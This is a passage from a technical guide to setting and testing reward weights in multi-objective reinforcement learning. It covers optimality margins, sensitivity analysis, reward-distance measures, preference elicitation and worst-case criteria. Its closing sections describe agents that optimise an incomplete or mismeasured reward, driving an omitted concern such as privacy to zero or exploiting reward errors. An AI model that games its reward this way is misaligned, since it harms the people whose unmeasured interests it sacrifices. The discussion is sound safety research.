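In a small environment with known transition probabilities, the designer can calculate the exact limits. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, start from a condition that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. As in tracing a coverage set, a policy is optimal as long as no single change of action would improve it in any state. Let **V** be the return vector that the policy earns from some state onwards, and **Q** the return vector from taking a different action there once and then following the policy. For weights **w**, the condition is:

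**w** · (**V** − **Q**) ≥ 0 for every alternative action in every state

The policy is fixed, so **V** and **Q** do not depend on the weights, and every inequality is linear in the weights. Together, the inequalities define a convex region of the weight space.

The four-policy example works like a single state with four actions. For B = (8, 5), the inequalities are:

| Alternative | Condition for B to stay optimal | Limit on the safety weight |
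|---|---|---|
| A | −2(1 − s) + 5s ≥ 0 | s ≥ 2/7 (0.286) |
| C | 4(1 − s) − 2s ≥ 0 | s ≤ 2/3 |
| D | 6(1 − s) − 5s ≥ 0 | s ≤ 6/11 (0.545) |

At s = 0.5, the weight can fall by 0.214 but rise by only 0.045. Moving it to 0.416, the middle of the interval, would still produce B and leave a margin of 0.13 on both sides. For a designer who worries more about imperfect training, s = 4/9 is a better choice because B's lead in weighted return over the next-best policy is largest there, at 1.11 compared with 0.5 at s = 0.5.

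With several weights, a separate margin for each one can be misleading. Suppose task, safety and comfort all have a weight of 1, and a reckless policy gains 10 more units of task return than a careful one but loses 8 of safety and 8 of comfort. The careful policy is at least as good as long as 8λ₁ + 8λ₂ ≥ 10, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on safety and comfort. Either weight alone can fall by 75%, but if both fall together, they can fall by only 37.5%. Oh and Kim point out that the sensitivity output of standard linear-programming software has the same weakness, because it considers each reward separately.

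To find the margin for a combined change, the designer draws a straight line through the chosen weights in the direction of that change and calculates where it crosses each boundary. The nearest crossing on each side sets the margin. Oh and Kim use this line search to move quickly from one region to the next.

The region of weights in which one policy stays optimal can be small. In randomly generated environments with 64 states, five actions and four adjustable reward parameters, Oh and Kim found an average of 10,697 policies that were each optimal for some setting of those parameters. If their regions were equal in size, each would be about as large as a box covering a tenth of each parameter's range. But neighbouring policies may differ only in what the agent does in one rarely visited state. The designer should therefore continue along the line until a policy fails the outer criterion,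 and report both that distance and the distance to the first change of policy.

### What a local derivative leaves out

A quicker check is to calculate how fast the best weighted return changes with the weights. Inside an optimality region, this needs no further training. The rate of change with respect to s is the slope of the current policy's line, which is its safety return minus its task return (−3 for B). If the weights don't have to sum to one, the slope with respect to each weight is the policy's return on that objective.

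The slope predicts the weighted return well. From s = 0.5 to s = 0.55, it predicts a fall from 6.5 to 6.35, and the best return at 0.55 is 6.40. But the optimal policy changes from B to D over the same step, and the slope at 0.5 does not indicate this change because B's own returns stay constant throughout its region.

The designer gets some warning of a change in behaviour if the policy randomises. With the entropy bonus of 0.25 from the earlier example, raising s from 0.40 to 0.41 adds about 0.05 to the expected safety return, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.27. The designer can look for this acceleration in agents trained with an entropy bonus, although it appears only close to the critical weight.

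### A guaranteed margin from the lead over other actions

*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) gives an exact example of such a switch. The method subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, from the task reward when an action's outcomes differ from those the designer prefers. In the example, the agent chooses once between two actions. The first has no reward and no penalty, and the second has a reward of 1 and an unweighted penalty of log 4, or about 1.386. The second action is better as long as 1 − 1.386β is positive, so the switch comes at β = 1/log 4, or about 0.721. The agent's task reward falls from 1 at β = 0.5 to 0 at β = 0.75.

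They also prove a condition under which adding a penalty cannot change the optimal policy. In every state, the best action must lead every alternative by at least some amount Δ in expected return. If the penalty is never negative and never exceeds C at any step, the policy stays optimal as long as:

β × C/(1 − γ) < Δ

The left-hand side is the largest total penalty the agent could accumulate. In the one-step example, Δ is 1 and γ is 0, so the condition gives the exact threshold, 0.721. In a long task with γ = 0.99 and the same Δ and C, it would guarantee only values of β below 0.0072. The condition gives no guarantee when two actions tie, because any positive weight can then favour one of them.

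The same argument applies to changing a weight that is already positive. With the task weight fixed at 1 and λ = 1, B scores 13 and D scores 12, a lead of 1. The safety return ranges from 0 to 10, so B is guaranteed to stay ahead if λ moves by less than 0.1. This gives a guaranteed range of 0.9 to 1.1, while the true range is 0.4 to 1.2. The bound is cautious, but it can be calculated from the lead and the largest possible difference in safety return, without listing every rival policy.

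### Checking a trained agent

For an agent trained with a neural network, the designer usually can't calculate Δ or the full set of inequalities. The check that takes the least computation uses the return vectors saved during the search and needs no new runs. For each saved policy, the designer calculates the weights at which it would overtake the chosen one. If the search found B and D, this gives the boundary at 6/11. This is only an upper limit on the margin, because a policy the search missed may overtake the chosen one sooner. The extra policy E = (4, 8.4), for example, overtakes B at 0.541. A few training runs just inside the calculated boundary can test for this.

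The other methods need new runs. The table assumes that the task weight stays at 1 and eight other weights vary, with one seed and an hour per run:

| Method | Training runs | For eight weights | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2d + 1 | 17 | 17 hours |
| Morris screening, r = 10 | r(d + 1) | 90 | 4 days |
| Sobol indices, N = 500 | N(d + 2) | 5,000 | 7 months |

Changing one weight at a time, up and down from its chosen value, detects large individual effects near that value. It misses the effects of changing several weights together, and any switch in behaviour that requires a change larger than the step tested.

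Morris screening covers the whole range of weights. It starts from a random point and changes the weights one at a time, in random order, until each has moved once. Each move gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the result divided by the change in the weight. The procedure runs r times in all, each time from a different starting point. A weight matters if its elementary effects are large on average, ignoring sign. If they vary widely, the weight's effect depends on its own value or on the values of the other weights, either because the result jumps as the weight changes or because the weights interact.

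In the four-policy example, moving s up by 0.2 from starting points of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 changes the safety return by 5, 0, 5 and 0. Dividing these changes by 0.2 gives elementary effects of 25, 0, 25 and 0, which have an average of 12.5 and a standard deviation of 14.4. The large spread correctly suggests a jump but does not show where it is.

Sobol indices divide the variance of the results among the weights. The first-order index of a weight is the share of the variance due to that weight alone. The total index also includes every interaction involving that weight. The difference between the two indices shows how much the weight interacts with the others (*Assessing Ranking and Effectiveness of Evolutionary Algorithm Hyperparameters*, 2022).

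The total index is essential when several requirements must hold together. Suppose again that success needs all eight weights to fall within a particular 30% of their ranges. Each weight's first-order index is then only 0.0002, but its total index is 0.70. A designer who looked only at the first-order indices would conclude that none of the weights matter. Both indices would also be very hard to estimate, since 5,000 random weight vectors would probably contain no successes. Varying the weights within a moderate range, such as 20% either way, is therefore a better way to check weights that have already been chosen.

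*Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis of Hyperparameters in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that Sobol indices measure only contributions to variance, so they don't show the direction of an effect or where behaviour switches. The standard Sobol method also assumes that the inputs are independent, according to *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a comparative case study* (2024). Weights that must sum to one are not independent, so the task weight stays fixed here.

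*Learning to Choose* (2026), a paper on automatically selecting statistical methods, recommends Morris screening when there are at least ten inputs and Sobol indices would take too much computation. When each evaluation is a training run, Sobol indices take too much computation with far fewer weights. It is sensible to screen with Morris first and then analyse only the most influential inputs, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes as frequent practice. If screening leaves two of the eight weights, Sobol indices with N = 500 need 2,000 runs.

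That is still too many runs for most designers, so they usually have to fit a surrogate model to perhaps 100 or 200 real runs and calculate the indices from its predictions. *Learning to Choose* recommends a polynomial surrogate only when the response is smooth and there are at least 500 runs per input, which would mean 4,000 runs for eight weights. A Gaussian process can work with fewer, but it tends to smooth over critical weights, so designers should train real agents where the surrogate predicts the sharpest change.

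Another way to save runs is to reuse those from a random search. *Goal-Oriented Sensitivity Analysis* describes measures of dependence that need only N runs instead of N(d + 2). *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) estimates first-order indices from existing samples and discards any that are too small to distinguish from noise. In a test on a neural network's 10,696 internal parameters, this left 209. First-order indices can miss weights that matter only in combination.

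### Separating the weights' effects from seed noise

In a sensitivity analysis with one seed per weight setting, noise may look like an effect of the weight. Even three seeds may be too few. Wu and colleagues trained an agent to find a key and unlock a door in a simulated task. Averaged over three seeds, its success rate was 98% with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 90.5% with no penalty. They give no results for individual seeds, but if success rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of the difference would be 8.2 points, larger than the 7.5-point difference. Wu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive and do not claim statistical significance.

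The designer should first train several agents with the chosen weights to measure how much behaviour varies between random seeds. With five seeds for each of two weight vectors, a difference has to be about 1.3 times the standard deviation between seeds to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 32 seeds for each vector.

Noise also inflates the measures in a larger analysis. If every run uses a new seed and noise accounts for 30% of the variance, even a weight with no effect will have a total Sobol index of about 0.3. One remedy is to include a dummy weight that doesn't multiply any reward, so changing it only means training again with a new seed. Any real weight whose measured effect is no larger than the dummy's may have no effect. If the safety return varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 and the step is 0.2, the dummy's average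 effect in a Morris screening will be about 5.6, compared with the 12.5 calculated above for s. A dummy adds ten runs to the 90-run screening.

Averages can also hide a switch, since near a critical weight some seeds may learn B and others D. The designer should count how many seeds produce each behaviour as well as comparing means. Testing several snapshots from the end of each run also helps. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found final performance to be a noisy measure, because an agent's performance can collapse in the middle of training or near its end.

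### When the environment may change too

The weights may be right but the transition probabilities wrong, and the two kinds of error interact. Suppose a fast robot earns 1 at every step but has a probability p of crashing, which costs λ and ends the episode. A slow robot earns 0.5 at every step and never crashes. With a discount factor of 0.9, the slow robot's return is 5 and the fast robot's is:

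(1 − λp) / (0.1 + 0.9p)

Setting the two equal shows that fast driving is better as long as p × (λ + 4.5) is below 0.5. The better choice switches at a crash probability of 5% when λ = 5.5 and 1% when λ = 45.5. The boundary is a curve, so the straight-line calculations for weights alone no longer apply.

*Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* (Chan and Maaz, 2024) gives a method for calculating such boundaries exactly for any number of uncertain quantities. Chan and Maaz developed it for medicine, where researchers compare the lifetime costs and benefits of treatments. For a fixed policy, the discounted return is one polynomial divided by another, as in the robot example, and the denominator is always positive. The claim that one treatment is better than another can therefore be written as a polynomial inequality.

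Cylindrical algebraic decomposition then divides the space of possible values into cells. Within each cell, every polynomial keeps the same sign, so the same treatment is better throughout. The number of cells normally grows doubly exponentially with the number of quantities. Chan and Maaz prove that it grows only singly exponentially for problems of this type, but this growth still limits the method to small models.

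In one of the paper's case studies, a grid of test points could easily have given the wrong shape for a curved boundary. In another, the exact method showed that a treatment was cost-effective over a wider range of values than the original analysis reported. The paper also cites a review of such studies, in which 86% varied one quantity at a time and only 45% varied several together.

The method compares two policies the designer has already specified. It does not retrain the agent for each new set of values, so a third policy might be better than both. If only the weights are uncertain, the method is unnecessary, because the boundary between the two policies is a flat surface that the designer can calculate from their return vectors.

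Testing random deviations cannot replace an exact analysis. In *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers*, a study of when hospitals should move patients to intensive care, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) found that small errors in the transition probabilities could substantially worsen mortality and length of stay when the errors combined in the most harmful way. Ordinary sensitivity analysis, including tests of random deviations, does not capture such combinations.

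### Comparing rewards without training

Reward-distance measures compare two reward functions directly, so the designer can check thousands of weight changes without training an agent for each. The first was EPIC, from Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It has two steps. The first removes potential shaping, a kind of extra reward that depends only on the difference between a score for the next state and one for the current state. Such rewards cancel out over an episode and do not affect which policy is optimal. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

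distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises one reward instead of the other, its regret is at most:

16 × K × ‖R‖ × distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the overall size of the reward function, and K, which is at least 1, measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies make. With K = 1, ‖R‖ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1,600 times the distance. If every reward is between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 200, so the bound is useful only for distances below 0.125. In a problem with 100 states and four actions, sampling all transitions evenly guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. With K at 40,000, the bound is useful only for distances below about 0.000003.

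A small distance also does not mean that the optimal policy stays the same. The table compares two new weights with s = 0.5 in the four-policy example, again treating the policies as actions in a single state:

| New safety weight | Optimal policy | Regret of keeping B | EPIC distance from s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | B | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | D | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The change that alters behaviour has the smaller EPIC distance, because EPIC compares all the rewards, not only the best option. From 0.5 to 0.55, B and D swap places at the top and little else changes, while at 0.40 A rises from last place to second. The distance is useful if training is imperfect and may return a lower-ranked policy, but it does not show how close the weights are to a switch.

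*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises EPIC's bound because it depends on the size of the rewards and not on how much the policies' returns differ. If all policies have nearly the same return, a loss that is small relative to the rewards can be most of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC can also give a positive distance between two rewards that rank all policies the same way.

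STARC measures fix both problems by also accounting for the transition probabilities. In finite environments, the largest possible regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. But the constants depend on the environment, so the designer cannot work out how large the regret could be from the distance alone. In the table above, the usual version of STARC gives the same distances as EPIC, so it does not reveal the switch either.

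In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with actual regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC ordered the distances correctly, but its values were inaccurate. On a scale from 0 to 2, it estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which always increases the estimate.

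*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts the distance between almost all pairs of reward functions near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the version of the distance that the paper describes, the geometry suggests 0.71, the value for two uncorrelated rewards. Either way, a distance of 0.5 indicates very different rewards, not rewards that half agree.

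Both measures depend on good data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) shows that EPIC can be very inaccurate when the sample misses most transitions. On a 10 × 10 board there are at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400. STARC's usual version avoids impossible transitions but requires estimates of future return, which take more computation.

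For reward weights, the designer has to adjust each objective's reward only once, because the adjusted version of a weighted reward is the weighted sum of the objectives' adjusted rewards. Each new weight vector then needs only a short calculation. The distances are most useful for deciding which weight changes to test with training runs.

### What to report

A short record lets other people see how much the weights can change before someone has to test the agent again. Suppose a designer chose s = 0.5 and trained five agents at each of s = 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. All the agents learned B at the first two weights, and at 0.55 one learned B and four learned D. The record could read:

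| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chosen weights and behaviour | s = 0.5, task return 8, safety return 5 |
| Margins | No change at 0.05 below, change within 0.05 above |
| Nearest behavioural change | Task return falls to 2 and safety return rises to 10 |
| Closest saved rival | D, 0.5 behind in weighted return, overtakes at s = 0.545 |
| Seeds | Five per weight, with the same behaviour in 5, 5 and 1 of them |
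| Untested directions | s below 0.45 or above 0.55, other reward units, changes in the environment, other training settings |

The number of untested combinations grows quickly with the number of weights. If each of eight weights may be 10% too high or too low, there are 256 combinations in which all eight are off. Changing one weight at a time takes 16 runs besides the baseline and tests none of these combinations. The designer can at least test the combination that most favours the closest competing saved policy, by raising the weight on every objective where that policy does better and lowering the other weights.

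## When the right weights are uncertain: asking people and guarding against the worst case

A designer may have to choose a policy before anyone can specify the exact weights. Suppose the owners of the agent in the four-policy example agree only that the safety weight s should lie between 0.3 and 0.7. B = (8, 5) is optimal up to s = 6/11 (0.545) and D = (2, 10) is optimal above that, so either policy could be the right one. The designer can ask questions to narrow the range, or pick a policy that does tolerably well across all of it.

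### What one answer reveals

People find it hard to state a weight, but they can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. If someone prefers a policy with return vector **V** to one with return vector **V′**, and their preferences follow a weighted sum, then:

**w** · (**V** − **V′**) > 0

This inequality cuts the weight space along a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. Preferring B to A means that s is above 2/7, and preferring B to D means that s is below 6/11. B is optimal for every s between those bounds, so the two answers are enough to choose it even if the designer knew nothing about s beforehand. If the designer already knows that s is between 0.3 and 0.7, the second answer is enough, because A is never optimal in that range.

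The designer needs policies to compare, so the questions come either after computing a coverage set or during training. A common rule is to choose the comparison whose less informative answer rules out the most weight space. If the weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, comparing A with C = (4, 7) splits the range at 0.462, so either answer removes at least 40% of it. Comparing B with D guarantees only 39%. The rule therefore starts with A and C, although neither is ever the best policy in this range. If the person prefers C, the designer still has to ask about B and D, and asking about them first would have identified the best policy in one question.

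### Asking while the agent learns

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) used this rule during training. The method first learns a reward from each expert's demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. It then keeps a probability distribution over the weights on these rewards and any hand-written ones. The agent trains on the distribution's average weights, an expert compares two of its recorded episodes, and the program updates the distribution before training resumes. Once the rewards are learned, the search for weights takes one training run.

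In one test, an agent on a small grid could rescue six lost people or stand at a fire extinguisher. The researchers wrote a reward for the extinguisher by hand and learned a reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. Each question compared episodes, and the answer was always the one with more people rescued, with ties broken by time at the extinguisher. The agents learned to put rescue first after about 10 questions. After 25, they rescued 5.76 people on average and still spent 40 of the 75 steps at the extinguisher.

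After 1,000 questions, a competing method that learns one reward from comparisons alone rescued 5.62 people and spent 12 steps at the extinguisher. The gap between 25 and 1,000 questions overstates the benefit of searching over weights, because the competing method had neither the demonstrations nor the hand-written reward. A formula also supplied all the answers, so the test does not show how many questions real people would need to answer.

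Choosing the questions carefully helped. In a larger delivery task, agents matched the intended priorities better as the number of carefully chosen questions grew, whereas 50 randomly chosen questions gave a worse match than 25.

*Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, AAAI 2026), a short paper, removes the need for hand-written rewards. A language model writes several simple reward functions, and the program fits their weights to people's comparisons. When the weights change, the policy moves along the Pareto front instead of training from scratch. On two of four simulated robot tasks, the method roughly matched a reward designed by experts, and on a third, opening a cabinet door, it did better. These results don't support the abstract's claim that the method outperforms expert rewards on most tasks. The paper reports success rates but not the number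 of comparisons, so a designer cannot use it to estimate how many comparisons to ask people for.

### When answers are noisy

One wrong answer can rule out the correct weights for good. Most methods therefore treat each answer as evidence, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. If one option leads another by x in weighted return, the model gives the probability that a person prefers it as:

1 / (1 + e^(−x))

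At s = 0.5, B leads D by 0.5, so a person would choose B only 62% of the time. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability that B is optimal is 61% before any questions. It rises to 80% after one answer in favour of B over D, 90% after two and 95% after three. These figures assume that errors are independent, so asking the same person the same question three times may raise the probability much less.

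The units of the rewards also matter. If every return were ten times larger, the same model would reach 97% after a single answer. Peschl and colleagues therefore rescale each learned reward before asking questions.

They also replaced some of the simulated answers with random ones. Replacing 10% made the match with the intended priorities much worse, and replacing more did less additional damage. Even with 30% random answers, deliberately chosen questions gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers. Real mistakes may be more harmful than random ones if people consistently overlook the same thing.

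Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, estimate how the number of comparisons grows. For d objectives, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, their bound is proportional to:

d × ln(1/δ) / ε²

Going from two objectives to eight would multiply the number of questions by only four, far less than a grid would grow. Halving the error would also take four times as many questions. The proofs are only sketched, and the formula omits constants that could be large, so it is better evidence for the slow growth than for any specific number of questions.

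### When people disagree

Disagreement between people can look like noise but needs different treatment. Suppose half the owners prefer B to D and the rest prefer D to B. A model with a single set of weights would put s at about 6/11, where the two policies tie, and more answers from the same people would not help.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues sort people into groups instead. Their algorithm learns one shared reward for each value and a separate weight vector for each group. It repeatedly assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict their answers, then refits the rewards and weights. A single weight-conditioned network provides a policy for every group.

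They tested it on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the second, 28 people had different priorities for a car's safety, comfort and progress. The algorithm found four or five groups of firefighters, and the groups' weights predicted 96.8% of individual preferences on new comparisons, against 92.2% for an earlier method. For the car, the figures were 90.8% and 89.0%.

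In the firefighter test, these results took 1.32 million judgements of pairs of episodes. The program asked each of 11 simulated people about 300 pairs every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. Each judgement included separate answers for the two values and for the person's overall preference. Real people could not answer this many questions, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the number must fall before anyone can use the method in practice.

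In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose an agent that reads the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, instead of asking explicit questions. It would start with a default policy and switch to another trained policy if the user seemed unhappy. They have not tested the idea, and they point out that the user can react only after the agent has already misbehaved.

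Grouping people also does not determine which group's policy to use. A personal assistant can use a different policy for each group, but a city with one traffic system has to choose one policy for everyone.

### Limiting the largest regret

If nobody can answer more questions, the designer can choose the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, apply this criterion, called minimax regret, to agents with uncertain rewards. It takes three steps:

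1. For each policy and each possible set of weights, calculate the regret against the best policy for those weights.
2. Find each policy's largest regret over all the possible weights.
3. Choose the policy for which this largest regret is smallest.

A policy's regret is a convex function of the weights, so its maximum lies at an end of the range:

| Policy | Regret at s = 0.3 | Regret at s = 0.7 | Largest regret |
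|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| B | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| C | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

B is the best single policy. If the agent may choose at random before each episode, it can lower its worst-case regret by playing D with probability p and B otherwise. The regret is then 2.7p at one end of the weight range and 1.7(1 − p) at the other. The worst case is smallest when these are equal, at p = 0.39, where both are 1.04. For any true weight in the range, no policy has an expected weighted return more than 1.04 above that of this mixture.

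The guarantee depends on the assumed range of weights. If the true weight is 0.8, the mixture's regret is 1.72. A designer who is unsure about the limits of the range should widen them and accept a larger worst-case regret. The guarantee also covers only the average over episodes, since each episode follows either B or D.

Minimax regret also helps to choose questions. Asking the person to compare B with D would reduce the largest regret from 1.04 to zero, whichever answer they gave. Asking them to compare A with C could leave it as high as 0.60, although that question guarantees a larger cut in the range.

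Regan and Boutilier found the same effect on a larger scale. Each of their questions was whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some number. In random environments with 50 unknown rewards, they compared two ways of choosing the next question. The first was to pick the reward with the widest remaining range. The second also took into account how often the current policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, earned each reward.

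The second rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. The remaining questions proved that the policy was good. At that point, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. The first rule left only 16%, but had learned less about which policy to choose. In a test on allocating computing resources, the second rule asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.

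The simulated users never made mistakes, and the paper leaves noisy answers to future work. The exact calculation also becomes slow as the environment grows, although an approximation kept the average error below 10% in the tests.

### Raising the lowest return

Another cautious choice is to maximise the return on whichever objective does worst. This max-min return needs no weights, but it is closely connected to them:

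highest achievable minimum return = lowest value, over all weights, of the best weighted return

One half of this holds because a weighted average of a policy's returns is never below the smallest of them. So the best weighted return is at least as high as the max-min return at every set of weights. The other half uses the same strong duality as Lagrange multipliers, so the agent must be able to randomise.

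In the four-policy example, the best weighted return falls to 70/11, or about 6.36, at s = 6/11 and then rises. The agent can average this value on both objectives by playing B in 73% of episodes and D in 27%. The best single policy is B, whose lower return is 5.

*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) proves this equality for finite environments and builds an algorithm on it. The best weighted return is convex in the weights, so the algorithm can minimize it by moving downhill. In the four-policy example, however, B and D tie at that minimum, so the weights alone do not select the right mixture.

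As before, an entropy bonus breaks the tie. With a bonus of 0.25, the minimum moves to s = 0.52. The agent plays B 72% of the time, D 26% and C 2%, and both returns are about 6.35, almost the best possible.

The algorithm finds the reward weights within a single training run. At each update, it makes about 20 copies of the current value network, trains each one briefly with slightly different reward weights, and fits a straight line to the results. The slope shows which way to move the reward weights.

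One test simulated a road junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, where each of the four objectives was to reduce waiting on one road. The worst road had a return of −1,455 with this algorithm and −2,397 with equal weights. The learned weights were 0.43 and 0.30 for the two busy roads and 0.15 and 0.12 for the quiet ones. Another test, collecting two types of object in a maze, is weaker evidence of fairness because the agent could collect everything, so the objectives didn't really conflict.

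Max-min return requires the objectives to be measured in comparable units. If the designer measured safety on a scale ten times finer, B would be (8, 50), and the max-min choice would be to use A in 81% of episodes and B in the rest. Average safety would fall to less than 1 on the old scale. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off objective must therefore first decide which values on the different objectives count as equally good.

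### Averages, bad tails and who is protected

If the designer can put probabilities on the weights, the simplest choice is the policy with the highest average weighted return. A weighted return is linear in the weights, so the designer can find this policy by training once with the average weights. If s is spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, its average is 0.5 and the chosen policy is B. B's regret averages 0.33 but can reach 1.7.

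Risk-averse criteria give extra weight to bad outcomes. BROIL, which Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik introduced in 2020, maximises a weighted mix of the average return and the conditional value at risk, which here is the average return over the least favourable share of the possible rewards. If that share is the worst tenth, the best policy in the example is the same mixture of B and D as for max-min return until the weight on the average return reaches about 75%, and B alone above that.

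| Criterion | Choice for s between 0.3 and 0.7 | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | B | An owner who can offset losses under some weights with gains under others |
| Minimax regret | B 61%, D 39% | The person whose weights fit the chosen policy worst |
| Max-min return | B 73%, D 27% | Whoever depends on the objective with the lowest return |
| BROIL, worst tenth | B 73%, D 27%, or B alone | An owner who can accept some bad cases but not very bad ones |

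The choice between average performance and minimax regret matters most when the range of weights represents different people rather than one person's uncertainty. The average can then be high because most people gain a little, even though a few lose a lot. Minimax regret limits everyone's loss and doesn't require the designer to estimate how many people hold each view. But it gives an extreme view as much influence as a common one, so the result depends heavily on whose views the designer includes.

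### No weights can replace a missing objective

Every method that searches for weights, with or without people's answers, assumes that the list of objectives is complete and that each reward measures what it should. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses what happens if the list is incomplete. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world, the agent's reward covers only some of them, and resources are limited. The agent can improve the rewarded features by taking resources from the others. The paper gives conditions under which continuing to optimise any such incomplete reward eventually makes the person's total utility arbitrarily low.

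To illustrate, suppose an agent divides 12 units of effort among the task, safety and privacy, and a person's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts. The designer forgot privacy and gave the other two equal weights:

| Stage of optimisation | Task | Safety | Privacy | Person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2.30 |
| Middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.16 |
| Later | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 1.94 |
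| Later still | 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | −0.33 |

The agent's reward rises at every stage, but the person is better off only at first. Different weights on the task and safety would change how the agent divides its effort between them, but privacy would still go to zero. A designer who stopped testing at the middle stage would see nothing wrong.

The argument depends on the agent being able to gain more of the rewarded features by giving up the missing one. If protecting privacy took no effort away from anything else, leaving it out of the reward might do no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The reward can refer to every feature, for example by discouraging changes to those the designer did not mention, or the person can revise the reward regularly.

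People's comparisons can reveal a missing objective. If someone prefers C to both B and D, no value of s explains their answers. They may have noticed something that the two returns do not measure, or they may want a minimum level of safety that a weighted sum cannot express. A model that allows for noise would treat these answers as mistakes, so the designer should look for them and ask people for their reasons. People should also see whole episodes when they compare policies, because a pair of returns covers only the objectives already on the list.

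Demonstrations can also fill some gaps. In Peschl and colleagues' delivery task, the hand-written reward did not account for fragile vases, and agents broke more of them as its weight rose. The experts had avoided the vases, so the rewards learned from their demonstrations discouraged breaking them. When the researchers trained an agent only on those rewards, it learned to break fewer vases even though they gave answers that favoured breaking them. The answers could change only the balance between the two rewards, and both discouraged breaking vases. This protection disappears if even one of the rewards does not account for the harm.

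### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) partly addresses this problem by treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the environments they had in mind, rather than as a complete definition. Suppose a designer wrote a reward for a robot and tested it only on grass and dirt. The reward gives lava a value of zero, but any other value would have produced the same good behaviour in those tests, so they provide no evidence that lava is harmless. The method therefore keeps a wide range of possible values for lava, and a risk-averse robot goes around it.

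This works only if the robot can recognise lava as something new. If its sensors cannot tell lava from dirt, it will treat both the same way. A very cautious robot may also avoid harmless new things, and the designer would have to tell it which ones are safe.

### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A reward can also measure the right objective badly. In their recent firefighter experiment, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learned rewards for the two values from a fixed set of comparisons. These rewards matched 86% of people's judgements on new comparisons, but the policies trained on them were useless, with a hypervolume of 0, against 40.5 for policies trained on the true rewards. When the program also asked about episodes that the agent produced during training, agreement rose to at least 95% and the hypervolume to 38.8.

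The fixed comparisons came from earlier behaviour, but training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the highest reward, including situations nobody has judged. Agreement with old comparisons is therefore a poor test of a reward. EMORL's automatic fluency score was also misleading, since it mostly rose while experts' ratings fell.

A better search can make this problem worse because it finds policies that exploit the error more fully. A designer can check for it by having people who haven't seen the scores judge new episodes from the final policy. If their ratings fall as the measured return rises, the designer should correct the reward before adjusting any weights.
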